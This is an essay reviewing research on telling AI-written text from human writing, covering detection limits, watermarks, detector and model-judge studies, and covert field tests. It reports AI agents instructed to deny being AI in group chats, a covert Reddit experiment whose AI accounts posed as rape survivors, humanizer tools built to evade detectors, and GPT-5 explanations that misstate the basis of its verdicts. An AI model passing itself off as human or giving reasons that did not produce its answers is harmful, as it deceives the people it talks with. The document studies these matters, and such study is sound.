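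A judge's hit rate can exceed their false alarm rate by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the two sources, so a panel's result sets a minimum for TV but not a maximum. The urologists' hit and false alarm rates (49.3% and 37.6%) imply a TV of at least about 0.12, give or take sampling error. The rates of Russell and colleagues' five experts (93% and 3%) imply at least 0.90 for those articles. Accuracy of exactly 50% implies only that TV is at least 0, which is always true. Accuracy below 50% also sets a minimum above 0, because the verdicts can be reversed, so the poetry readers' 46.6% implies a TV of at least about 0.07.

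Nobody can calculate TV for real writing because there are too many possible texts, so the evidence has to come from people and programs that try to tell the sources apart. If they all fail, TV could still be large, but this is less plausible when the failures include programs trained on thousands of examples.

### A limit on detectors, and a reply

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used TV to argue that detection will get harder as models improve. Most detectors give each text a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. Researchers often sum up such a detector by its AUROC, the area under the curve that plots hit rates against false alarm rates at every threshold. It equals the chance that a random machine text gets a higher score than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.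 Since the hit rate can never exceed the false alarm rate plus TV, the area has a ceiling:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance between human and machine text is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595. A detector that wrongly flags only 1% of human texts can then catch at most 11% of machine texts.

The theorem holds for any two sources, but the prediction also assumes that better models write more like people. Sadasivan and colleagues tested this assumption in two ways. They trained small networks of different sizes on artificial texts three tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word), for which they could calculate TV exactly, and the larger networks' output came closer to the original texts. They also estimated TV between web text and the output of four sizes of GPT-2, after replacing every token with one of five labels to keep the counting manageable.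 The estimates were lower for larger models.

The GPT-2 result is weak evidence. Reducing a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens to five labels discards most of the information that might distinguish the sources. This can only shrink the measured distance between them, so the estimate can be small even when the true distance is large. GPT-2 was also trained only to continue web text, while today's chatbots receive further training as assistants, which doesn't aim to make them write like the average person.

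Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the limit is too pessimistic when a detector has several samples from the same source, such as all the posts from a suspected bot account on social media. If the posts come independently from one source and the two sources being compared differ, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. The number of posts required grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single post, so halving TV quadruples the number. If TV is 0.1, somewhere between dozens and a few hundred posts should be enough for a good detector.

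Both results are correct. A moderator with an account's whole history has more evidence than an editor with one paragraph. But the reply assumes that one source wrote everything, so it is less useful when an account's owner writes some posts and generates others.

### One common word

Evidence also builds up within a single text. Suppose people use an ordinary word such as "that" or "for" once in every 100 words, and a model uses it twice as often. In 1,000 words, a person will use it about 10 times, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1. The model will use it about 20 times, roughly three standard deviations above the human average.

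A program that answers "machine" whenever the word appears 15 times or more would catch about 90% of the machine texts and wrongly flag about 8% of the human ones, so it would be right about 91% of the time from this count alone. In a 100-word text, the word appears on average once if a person wrote it and twice if a machine did. That gap is only one standard deviation, and the best rule is right about 67% of the time.

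Twenty uses of "that" in two or three pages look normal to readers, and even a reader who found them a little frequent would need to know the usual rate to be sure. A program can learn the rates of thousands of words from examples and add up many small differences. The calculation somewhat overestimates the program's performance, because it treats each word as an independent draw, while real writers use some words in clusters.

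### When fooling people made detection easier

The same effect appeared early on with GPT-2, now a very old model. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a separate rule then picks one. The simplest rule draws from the whole list, which occasionally produces a very unlikely word and a nonsensical sentence. "Top-k" sampling draws only from the *k* most likely tokens, while "nucleus" sampling draws from the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a set total.

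Ippolito, Duckworth and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, compared the three rules. For each one, they trained classifiers on about 250,000 machine passages and as many passages of web text. One classifier used BERT, a Google language model, and another only counted how often each token appeared. The human judges were university students who had gone through ten examples together. They guessed after seeing 16 tokens of a passage, and again each time the visible text doubled, up to a maximum of 192 tokens. The table shows accuracy on full-length passages.

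| Sampling rule | Students | BERT classifier | Token-counting classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k (40 likeliest tokens) | 64% | 88% | 79% |
| Nucleus (96% of the probability) | 77% | 81% | 60% |
| No restriction | 71% | 79% | 59% |

Top-k text was the hardest for the students to identify and the easiest for both classifiers. Choosing each token from only the 40 most likely removes the absurd words that people notice, but it makes common words too frequent, which a program can detect just by counting tokens.

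The students still beat the token counter easily on the other two kinds of text. They noticed when a passage drifted off its topic or contained a falsehood, such as the claim that Atlanta was the "information hub of the nation's capital". When trained on top-k passages, the better classifier was right only 44% of the time on passages from the unrestricted rule, which is worse than guessing.

Untrained workers on Mechanical Turk had scored around 50% on the same task. Ippolito and colleagues expected the gap between software and people to widen, because researchers would certainly build better detectors and it was unclear how to help people get better at the task. Milička and colleagues have since partly answered that question with their experiment on feedback.

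### Watermarks

A company can also deliberately add a watermark to its model's text, a pattern in the choice of words that readers can't see but that a program with a secret key can measure. Google uses one called SynthID-Text in its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works.

The watermark changes only the rule that picks the next token. The system combines the previous four tokens with the key to produce a random seed, which it uses to give every token in the vocabulary several scores, each 0 or 1. It draws candidates, for example eight, according to the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament to choose the next token. Each round uses a different score, and the higher-scoring token in each pair advances, with ties broken at random. To check a text, a program with the key recalculates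 the scores and averages them, without using the language model.

Ordinary text should average about 0.5, because its author's choices are unrelated to the scores. In a single round, the winner scores 1 unless both candidates score 0, so the average rises to 0.75 when the two candidates are different tokens. When they are the same token, there is nothing to choose between and the average stays at 0.5. If the candidates are the same half the time, one round gives an average of 0.625, which over 200 tokens is about 3.5 standard deviations above ordinary text. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, with later rounds adding less than earlier ones.

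The same calculation shows that the watermark fails when a model gives almost all the probability to a single word at each step. The candidates are then nearly always identical, so the tournament can't leave a detectable trace. Short or predictable texts are therefore hard to check. The problem tends to be worse with larger models, which usually give more of the probability to their top choices.

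In its standard form, the tournament picks each token with exactly the same probability as the unmarked model, averaged over the possible seeds. TV between marked and unmarked text from the same model is therefore 0 for a reader who sees one response and has no key, but it approaches 1 for a program with the key as the text gets longer. The distance between two sources depends on what information the judge has, and a human panel's score can't show this.

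Google also tried the watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, some marked and some not. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), the researchers compared how often users gave them a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and found no loss of quality. The users weren't looking for a watermark, so the trial shows that it didn't bother them, but not whether they could have detected it if they had tried.

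*Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced a watermark based on Google's SynthID-Text for all its models released after August 2, 2026, with no way to opt out. By November 8, Anthropic's support page also listed text watermarks for the older models Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5. The company said the mark survives light edits but not a complete rewrite. It offered its detection tool only to selected organizations, which did not include the paper's auditors. Most people therefore can't check a suspicious text for this mark, and a missing mark wouldn't prove that a person wrote the text, because other models may not use one.

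Companies could also store everything their models write and search the records for a suspicious text. This would work even if human and model text were statistically identical, because it doesn't rely on any difference in style. Dathathri and colleagues point out that companies would have to keep all their users' conversations, which raises privacy concerns.

### Detectors without a watermark

Teachers and editors mostly use detectors that look for ordinary differences between human and machine writing. Many of these detectors rely on the fact that language models tend to choose likely words more consistently than people do. Fraser and colleagues note that readers do not always notice this difference.

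Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors: the commercial programs Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, and the free RoBERTa. The 1,992 passages came from six genres, including news, novels, résumés and restaurant reviews. The researchers matched human texts with versions by GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They measured each detector's false positive (false alarm) rate and its false negative rate, the share of machine texts it misses.

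Pangram's false positive and false negative rates were essentially zero on passages of medium length or longer. They rose slightly on short passages, but Pangram still did well on texts under 50 words and on texts that StealthGPT, a "humanizer" program, had reworked to evade detection. OriginalityAI and GPTZero performed clearly worse. GPTZero was better at avoiding false accusations and OriginalityAI had the higher AUROC, but both had trouble with very short texts and humanized texts. Jabarian and Imas considered RoBERTa unsuitable for high-stakes decisions.

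If both error rates are near zero, the total variation distance between the human and machine passages must be near 1. The machine passages came from models that had recently been the best available, yet the two kinds of writing hardly overlapped for a program that could detect the differences. This agrees with Russell and colleagues' results, in which Pangram did about as well as the five experts. It also suggests that ordinary readers score poorly on similar texts mostly because they fail to notice the differences.

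A detector with a low error rate in a sample can still do harm in use. Fraser and colleagues note that researchers often report the hit rate at a fixed false positive rate to protect human writers. Jabarian and Imas recommend that an institution first set a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate it will accept, and then compare how many machine texts each detector catches. In their tests, only Pangram met a cap of 0.5% without missing many machine texts. At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would still flag up to 50 of them.

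Even a detector that makes no errors must be tested on about 600 human passages to show with 95% confidence that its false positive rate is under the 0.5% cap. The study had 1,992 passages in six genres, or on average at most 332 human passages per genre, which is too few to show this for résumés or novels separately.

Results can also change sharply with the kind of text. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested EditLens on three sets of German texts. EditLens is a detector trained on English to estimate how much AI has edited a text. Its AUROC was 0.99 for textbook summaries, 0.73 for newspaper segments and 0.57 for chat messages cut to 25 words. The prompts had asked the models for casual messages to friends or family, so these short texts lacked much of what a detector normally uses. Because EditLens was trained on a different language, its scores are weak evidence of how a detector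 trained on German would do.

Some tests named after Turing involve software but no human judges. *OpenTuringBench* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) contains more than 500,000 texts for training and testing detectors, and in its "Turing Test" software classifies each text as written by a person or a machine. The human texts in the main collection are all HuffPost articles, so a detector could score well partly by learning that site's style. Its score would not measure whether readers can tell the texts apart.

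### When people beat the models

Pangram's makers trained it for detection. General-purpose language models have often done worse than people when given only a text and a question about its source. In the speech experiment in *Human or Machine?*, for example, people scored 73% and nine models averaged 45%, though this usual summary leaves out what the models were doing.

In that experiment, 397 people listened to short recorded dialogues in an online game and decided whether the second speaker was a human or a machine. Some dialogues were between two people, some between a person and one of nine speech systems, and some consisted of synthetic voices reading a script. The AI judges heard 430 dialogues, of which 288 had a machine speaker, so a judge that always answered "machine" would have been right 67% of the time. The table shows how often each judge answered "machine" for each kind of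 dialogue, and the accuracy and d′ (sensitivity) calculated from those rates. The d′ column counts synthetic voices as machines.

| Judge | Two people | Person and AI system | Synthetic voices | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 84% | 64% | 73% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 4% | 27% | 1% | 41% | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% | 73% | 58% | 63% | 0.6 |
| SeaLLMs-Audio | 89% | 85% | 73% | 57% | −0.4 |
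| Average of nine models | 38% | 40% | 31% | 45% | about 0 |
| Model trained for the task | 5% | 97% | 93% | 96% | 3.3 |

People did better than every untrained model, but accuracy is a misleading way to rank the models. SeaLLMs-Audio scored 57% mostly because it answered "machine" to nearly everything, slightly more often when both speakers were people. GPT-4o Audio scored 41% but separated the two kinds of conversation at least as well as Gemini did. It nearly always answered "human", and when it answered "machine" it was usually right. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five false alarms.

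The last row shows that the recordings contained plenty of evidence for telling people from machines. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Omni, one of the nine models, to rate dialogues on 18 aspects of human-likeness, such as rhythm and emotional tone, and fed the ratings into a simple classifier. Accuracy rose from 42% to 96%, and the system recognized 93% of the synthetic voices even though its training had included none.

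### The same question, asked two ways

A model's verdict can also depend on the wording of the question. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, gave people and GPT models the same pairs of answers to questions about a character's thoughts or actions in a short story. A person wrote one answer in each pair and a model wrote the other. The researchers used only correct answers so that mistakes couldn't reveal the source.

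Half of the judges were asked to pick the human's answer and the other half to pick the AI's. Every pair had one of each, so these are logically the same question. The 3,824 people judged one pair each, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 judged the same pairs as often as people did. The table shows each group's d′.

| Machine answers by | Judge | "Pick the AI" | "Pick the human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | People | 1.36 | 1.10 |
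| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5 | People | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

GPT-4 was fairly accurate when asked to pick out the model's answer, but consistently wrong when asked to pick out the person's. Its own answers tended to be longer than people's, and as a judge it tended to choose the longer answer under both wordings. A researcher who had used only one wording would have misjudged GPT-4's ability.

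People were also better at picking the AI than at picking the human. The difference was large with GPT-5's answers, where their d′ values correspond to being right roughly 66% and 56% of the time, respectively. The usual three-party Turing test asks interrogators to pick the human, so it may use the harder wording, although results could differ between chats with a hidden partner and written answers.

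GPT-5 easily beat the people who judged the same pairs. The scores understate its advantage because each pair received only eight verdicts per wording, which limited d′ to about 2.56 after the standard correction for perfect scores.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether judges failed because the text contained no information about its source or because they missed that information. They measured twelve features of each answer, such as length, typos, punctuation and repetition, and trained a simple classifier on them. It identified the source in 98.3% of the pairs with GPT-4's answers and 92.5% of those with GPT-5's. GPT-5's answers were therefore somewhat harder to tell from human ones, but they still contained most of the identifying information when people did little better than guessing.

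Many judges still went by length, although GPT-5's answers, unlike GPT-4's, were not noticeably longer than human ones. GPT-5's main giveaways were dense punctuation and a lack of typos. Judges who frequently used chatbots relied more on the right clues, but only when asked which answer came from the AI.

The classifier had help that the judges lacked, because it learned from labeled pairs and people had coded two of its twelve features by hand. The models were also not told to sound human, and a prompt asking for a few typos might have removed one of the best clues.

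GPT-5's explanations were less reliable than its verdicts. The explanations listed detail, readability and an analytical tone as signs of AI, but in the verdicts all three counted toward a human author. Someone answering an accusation based on a GPT-5 verdict would therefore be arguing against reasons that hadn't produced it.

### What a model represents and what it answers

Laubrock examined the internal activity of the language models that served as judges. Researchers can record this activity as a model processes a text and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the text's source from it. If the probe succeeds and the model's own answer is wrong, the model has represented the difference without using it in its answer.

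Laubrock tested six open models and their chatbot versions on the three sets of German texts. Probes recognized the source well in all three, with a median d′ of 1.35 on the chat messages, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did as well or better. But when he asked the models directly whether a human or an AI had written a text, many of the results were near chance and a considerable number were below it. The chatbot version of Qwen3, for example, had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, meaning that it leaned more towards "AI" for the journalist's text than for the machine's.

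The extra training that turns a model into a chatbot usually made it worse at telling AI text from human text. On the same prompt, d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average. In the chat messages, most of the chatbots took long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, although the AI messages used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary. Jakesch and colleagues found that people make similar errors with online profiles. Adding 16 labeled examples to the prompt helped most of the models, which suggests that they had partly linked the right features to the wrong source.

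The open models were small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, but larger commercial models had similar trouble with the chat messages in a pilot study. Laubrock tested four of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the two that had written the AI messages. No model labeled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI under any of five prompts. GPT-5.4 recognized at most 7% of its own messages and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%.

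Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings separated human from model-written messages with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, so they often reflected a difference even when it answered "human". People who judged the same messages in a separate experiment reached 0.82, far above EditLens's 0.57. If the figure for people pools several verdicts on each message, a single reader would do worse.

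Current models can judge some kinds of text well. Desai and colleagues' AI judges did very well with whole stories and articles, which gave them more evidence than 25 words of casual chat.

Laubrock's results also suggest that no single set of clues marks machine writing in every kind of text. A probe trained on the newspaper segments tended to label human chat messages as machine-written and vice versa, with a median d′ of about −0.5. He then trained one open model further on about 2,000 correctly labeled examples of human and AI news. Its answers improved on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries, but on the chat messages it became more likely to mistake people for machines and vice versa.

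## Recognition outside guessing experiments

Nearly all the judges described so far knew that a machine might be involved, and in many experiments half of the texts were machine-written. A teacher marking essays gets no such warning and may see very few machine-written texts. Researchers have studied this situation by not telling people that a machine was involved, then either asking them about it later or waiting to see whether anyone objected.

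### Teammates nobody had mentioned

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 people from Prolific into groups of three for a ten-minute text chat. Each group ranked items salvaged from a plane crash by their survival value, debated whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, or invented a film plot. Some groups had three people, some had two people and an AI agent, and some had one person and two agents. The researchers told participants only that they would work with other participants. They instructed the agents to write at most 20 words at a time, make small mistakes, and deflect any question about being an AI ("lol, nope, just me here").

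After the chat, each person rated both teammates on scales such as humanness and trust, then marked each as "Human", "AI" or "Not sure".

| Teammate | "AI" | "Human" | "Not sure" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 217 (32%) | 358 (52%) | 110 (16%) | 685 |
| Person | 245 (28%) | 495 (56%) | 147 (17%) | 887 |

The group's d′ was 0.12, where 0 is chance performance, whether "Not sure" answers are excluded or counted as failures to answer "AI". Yan and colleagues conclude that people could not tell agents from humans above chance, but the 95% interval (−0.007 to 0.257) only just includes zero. Participants also gave agents a lower average humanness rating than people (5.10 against 5.40 out of 7), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They seem to have noticed some difference between agents and people, but not enough to be useful for telling them apart.

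In groups with one agent and two people, d′ was practically zero, so the slight ability to tell agents from people must come from the other groups. Subtracting the mixed groups from the totals suggests that people with two AI teammates called them AI roughly 36% of the time, compared with about 27% for people in all-human groups. Perhaps a chat with two agents felt slightly odd.

The average d′ for individuals was −0.012, which Yan and colleagues take as evidence that the group result did not mask a minority of skilled judges. Some participants may have been skilled, but each made only two judgments, too few to identify them. Someone with one human and one AI teammate could only get a d′ of 1.35, 0 or −1.35 after the standard correction for extreme rates, and a person who answered "AI" at random 28% of the time would get 1.35 one time in five. More than half of the participants had two teammates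 of the same kind, so they had either no hit rate or no false alarm rate, yet the published average includes them.

A statistical model trained on features of the messages identified the agent in 95% of 149 mixed groups, compared with 33% for guessing. The agents used fewer function words, such as "the" and "of", and scored higher on a measure of conversational style, yet participants were more likely to take a conversational teammate for a person. Participants also suspected that teammates who replied quickly were agents, although across all the groups slower replies indicated an agent.

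Participants had a task to finish and no reason to interrogate anyone, which makes the chat more realistic than a live Turing test. But the form at the end offered "AI" as an answer, which alerted them to the possibility. They chose it for more than a quarter of their human teammates, and nobody knows how many would have suspected anything if the researchers had not asked.

### Exam answers and forum comments

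In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) submitted exam scripts written by GPT-4 without asking markers to guess which scripts were machine-written. In the summer of 2023, they used 33 fake student accounts to submit 63 take-home exam scripts, almost unedited, in five psychology modules at the University of Reading. Real students submitted 1,134 scripts, so about 5% of the total was known to be machine-written.

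The markers, who were academics and trained PhD students, did not know about the study but did know about ChatGPT. Their department had told them to watch for answers that seemed too good to be true, covered material outside the course or cited references that didn't support the claims. They flagged 4 of the 63 GPT-4 scripts (6%) for any kind of misconduct and mentioned AI in only two cases. All four were sets of short answers; the markers flagged none of the 17 essays. With so few scripts, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 15%. On average, the GPT-4 scripts scored about half a grade class higher than the students' scripts.

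The paper doesn't report how many real scripts the markers flagged. If they flagged 6% of those too, they couldn't tell the difference, whereas if they flagged one in a thousand, they could tell the difference but rarely acted on it. Even that number would be hard to interpret, because Scarfe and colleagues think it very likely that some real students had used AI.

A flag can also start a misconduct case against a student, unlike a guess in an experiment. Some markers had been suspicious enough to run exam questions through ChatGPT and compare the results. The 6% therefore measures how often markers reported suspicions, and an unknown number may have had doubts without reporting them.

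Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) count 1,532 comments from 33 accounts in the archive that moderators later released. The Zurich team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that users "never raised concerns" that AI had written the comments.

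That suggests a hit rate of zero, but the summary doesn't explain how the team looked for such concerns. The forum's extensive civility rules, described in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), may have discouraged accusations. The comments were also not typical chatbot output, because the system wrote 16 drafts of each reply and a language model chose the best.

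Reddit did better than its users, removing 21 of the 34 accounts that the researchers disclosed, according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*. However, the order of events is unclear, and the company may have relied on how the accounts behaved rather than on their prose. Jaidka and Ahmed found that the AI comments did differ from human ones in their prose, appealing to authority more often, disagreeing more, and relying on outside sources where people drew on experience.

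Few researchers are likely to repeat this test. Some of the accounts posed as rape survivors or trauma workers. The university told 404 Media that it would not publish the results (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*), and the lead researcher received a warning.

*Staying vigilant in the Age of AI* (2024) describes a much smaller covert test, in which researchers circulated invented research findings and collected 36 responses. Fifteen (42%) recognized the deception. This rate is not comparable with the Reading figure, because a reader can reject a fake finding without knowing whether a person or a language model wrote it.

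### Why accurate readers make wrong accusations

Suppose a reader catches 90% of machine texts and wrongly accuses 10% of human authors. That reader would do better than almost every panel described so far. In an experiment with equal numbers of machine and human texts, 90% of the reader's accusations would be right.

Suppose the same reader marked 1,000 exam scripts, of which 5% were machine-written, as in the Reading study. The reader would flag 45 of the 50 machine scripts and 95 of the 950 human ones, so only 45 of the 140 flagged scripts, or 32%, would be machine-written.

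In symbols, with π again the share of machine texts, the share of accusations that are right is

π*H* / [π*H* + (1 − π)*F*]

The table applies the formula to the same reader at different base rates.

| Machine texts per 1,000 | Accusations | Correct accusations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 108 | 9 (8%) |
| 50 | 140 | 45 (32%) |
| 100 | 180 | 90 (50%) |
| 500 | 500 | 450 (90%) |

Detection software also makes many false accusations when AI text is rare. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of essays are AI-written, only about 16% of its flags are right. Russell and colleagues' five expert readers, judging alone, caught an average of 93% of AI articles and wrongly flagged 3% of human ones. At those rates, if 5% of articles were AI-written, about 62% of their accusations would be right.

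A reader who knows that machine texts are rare can compensate by demanding stronger evidence. In the bell-curve model, the reader who catches 90% of machine texts and wrongly accuses 10% of human authors has a d′ of about 2.6. If 5% of texts are machine-written, this reader would make the fewest mistakes by accusing only when a text is at least 19 times as typical of a machine as of a person. The reader would then catch 55% of the machine texts and accuse fewer than 1% of human authors, and about 80% of the accusations would be right. Sensible caution could therefore partly explain why the Reading markers flagged so few machine texts, although a 6% catch rate would be very cautious for anyone with that much skill.

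The share of text that is machine-generated varies widely between places online. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) cites an estimate by Graphite that nearly half of a random sample of English web pages were mainly AI-generated. On Reddit, *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) found very little machine text between 2022 and 2024, with peaks of up to 9% in some communities. A reader's suspicion that a text is machine-generated therefore deserves much more weight on an anonymous web page than it would have in most of the communities studied.

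Counting accusations also gives a poor estimate of the base rate. The reader in the example accuses 14% of the authors when only 5% of the scripts are machine-written. Anyone who knows the reader's error rates can correct for this by subtracting *F* from the share accused and dividing by *H* − *F*, which here gives (0.14 − 0.10)/0.80, or 5%. Those rates are usually unknown outside experiments.

### Suspicious book reviews

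Amazon customers sometimes accuse a book of being AI-written without being asked. For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Victor Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestsellers in eight categories. A language model scored how strongly each reviewer suspected AI authorship. Dibia also scored 50 of the reviews without seeing the model's scores, and the two sets of scores agreed on 49.

Thirty-eight reviews (4.4%) made the accusation. The rate was 35% for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews) and under 6% in every other category. Dibia chose critical reviews that Amazon ranked as most helpful, so these figures describe prominent complaints and not readers in general.

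Two of the 38 reviews turned out not to mention AI. Of the other 36, eight relied mainly on prose style, such as em dashes, seven relied mainly on shallow content, and seven gave no evidence. Four pointed to visible AI output in the book, such as strange pictures in a coloring book, and three said that the author did not seem to exist. Some reviewers treated bad grammar as a sign of AI, whereas the experts in Russell and colleagues' study had learned to associate AI with flawless grammar.

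Nobody knows who wrote most of these books, so the reviews can't provide a hit rate or a false alarm rate. At least two of the 36 accusations were false, because they were about books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Detection software couldn't reliably identify the AI-written books either. Dibia notes that leading detectors caught 97% of literary prose generated from an ordinary prompt, but only 3% from a model trained further on an author's works.

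In the reviews, a book's subject affected how readers explained their disappointment. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13.0% also blamed AI when the book was about AI or machine learning, compared with 4.4% for books on history, self-help and gardening. Readers of AI books may already have AI in mind, or those books may contain more machine text. Self-published books also attracted more suspicion than books from established publishers, perhaps because readers expect machine text in them or because they contain more of it.

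Dibia puts more trust in accusations when several reviewers of the same book make them and give concrete evidence, as happened with 4 of the 78 books. Probability partly supports this. If two readers each flag 90% of machine-written texts and 10% of human-written ones, and 5% of texts are machine-written, a text that both independently flag is machine-written 81% of the time. But reviewers can read one another's reviews, and a popular book has thousands of readers who could accuse it wrongly. The most accused title, *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, had 4,603 ratings or reviews and an average of 4.1 stars, so two or three accusations would mean little. Half of its 18 critical reviews contained one, which is harder to dismiss, though the title may have prompted the suspicion.

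### Joining the two kinds of evidence

In both field and laboratory studies, people without special practice miss most machine text. One reason is that Amazon reviewers and paid judges alike rely on clues such as poor grammar, which are about as likely to mislead them as to help. People appear to do worse in the field, with 6% of exam scripts flagged and no reported complaints on Reddit, but much of that difference could come from people not reporting their suspicions.

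Laboratory studies measure the false alarm rate, but their judges risk nothing by accusing someone and usually see far more machine text than a teacher would. Field studies have realistic stakes, but none described here reports how judges treated both machine text and text known to be written by a person. A university could measure both by repeating the Reading test with some answers that students had typed under supervision and counting how often markers flagged each kind. Asking the markers privately how suspicious they had been of each script would also help separate what they noticed from what they were willing to report.
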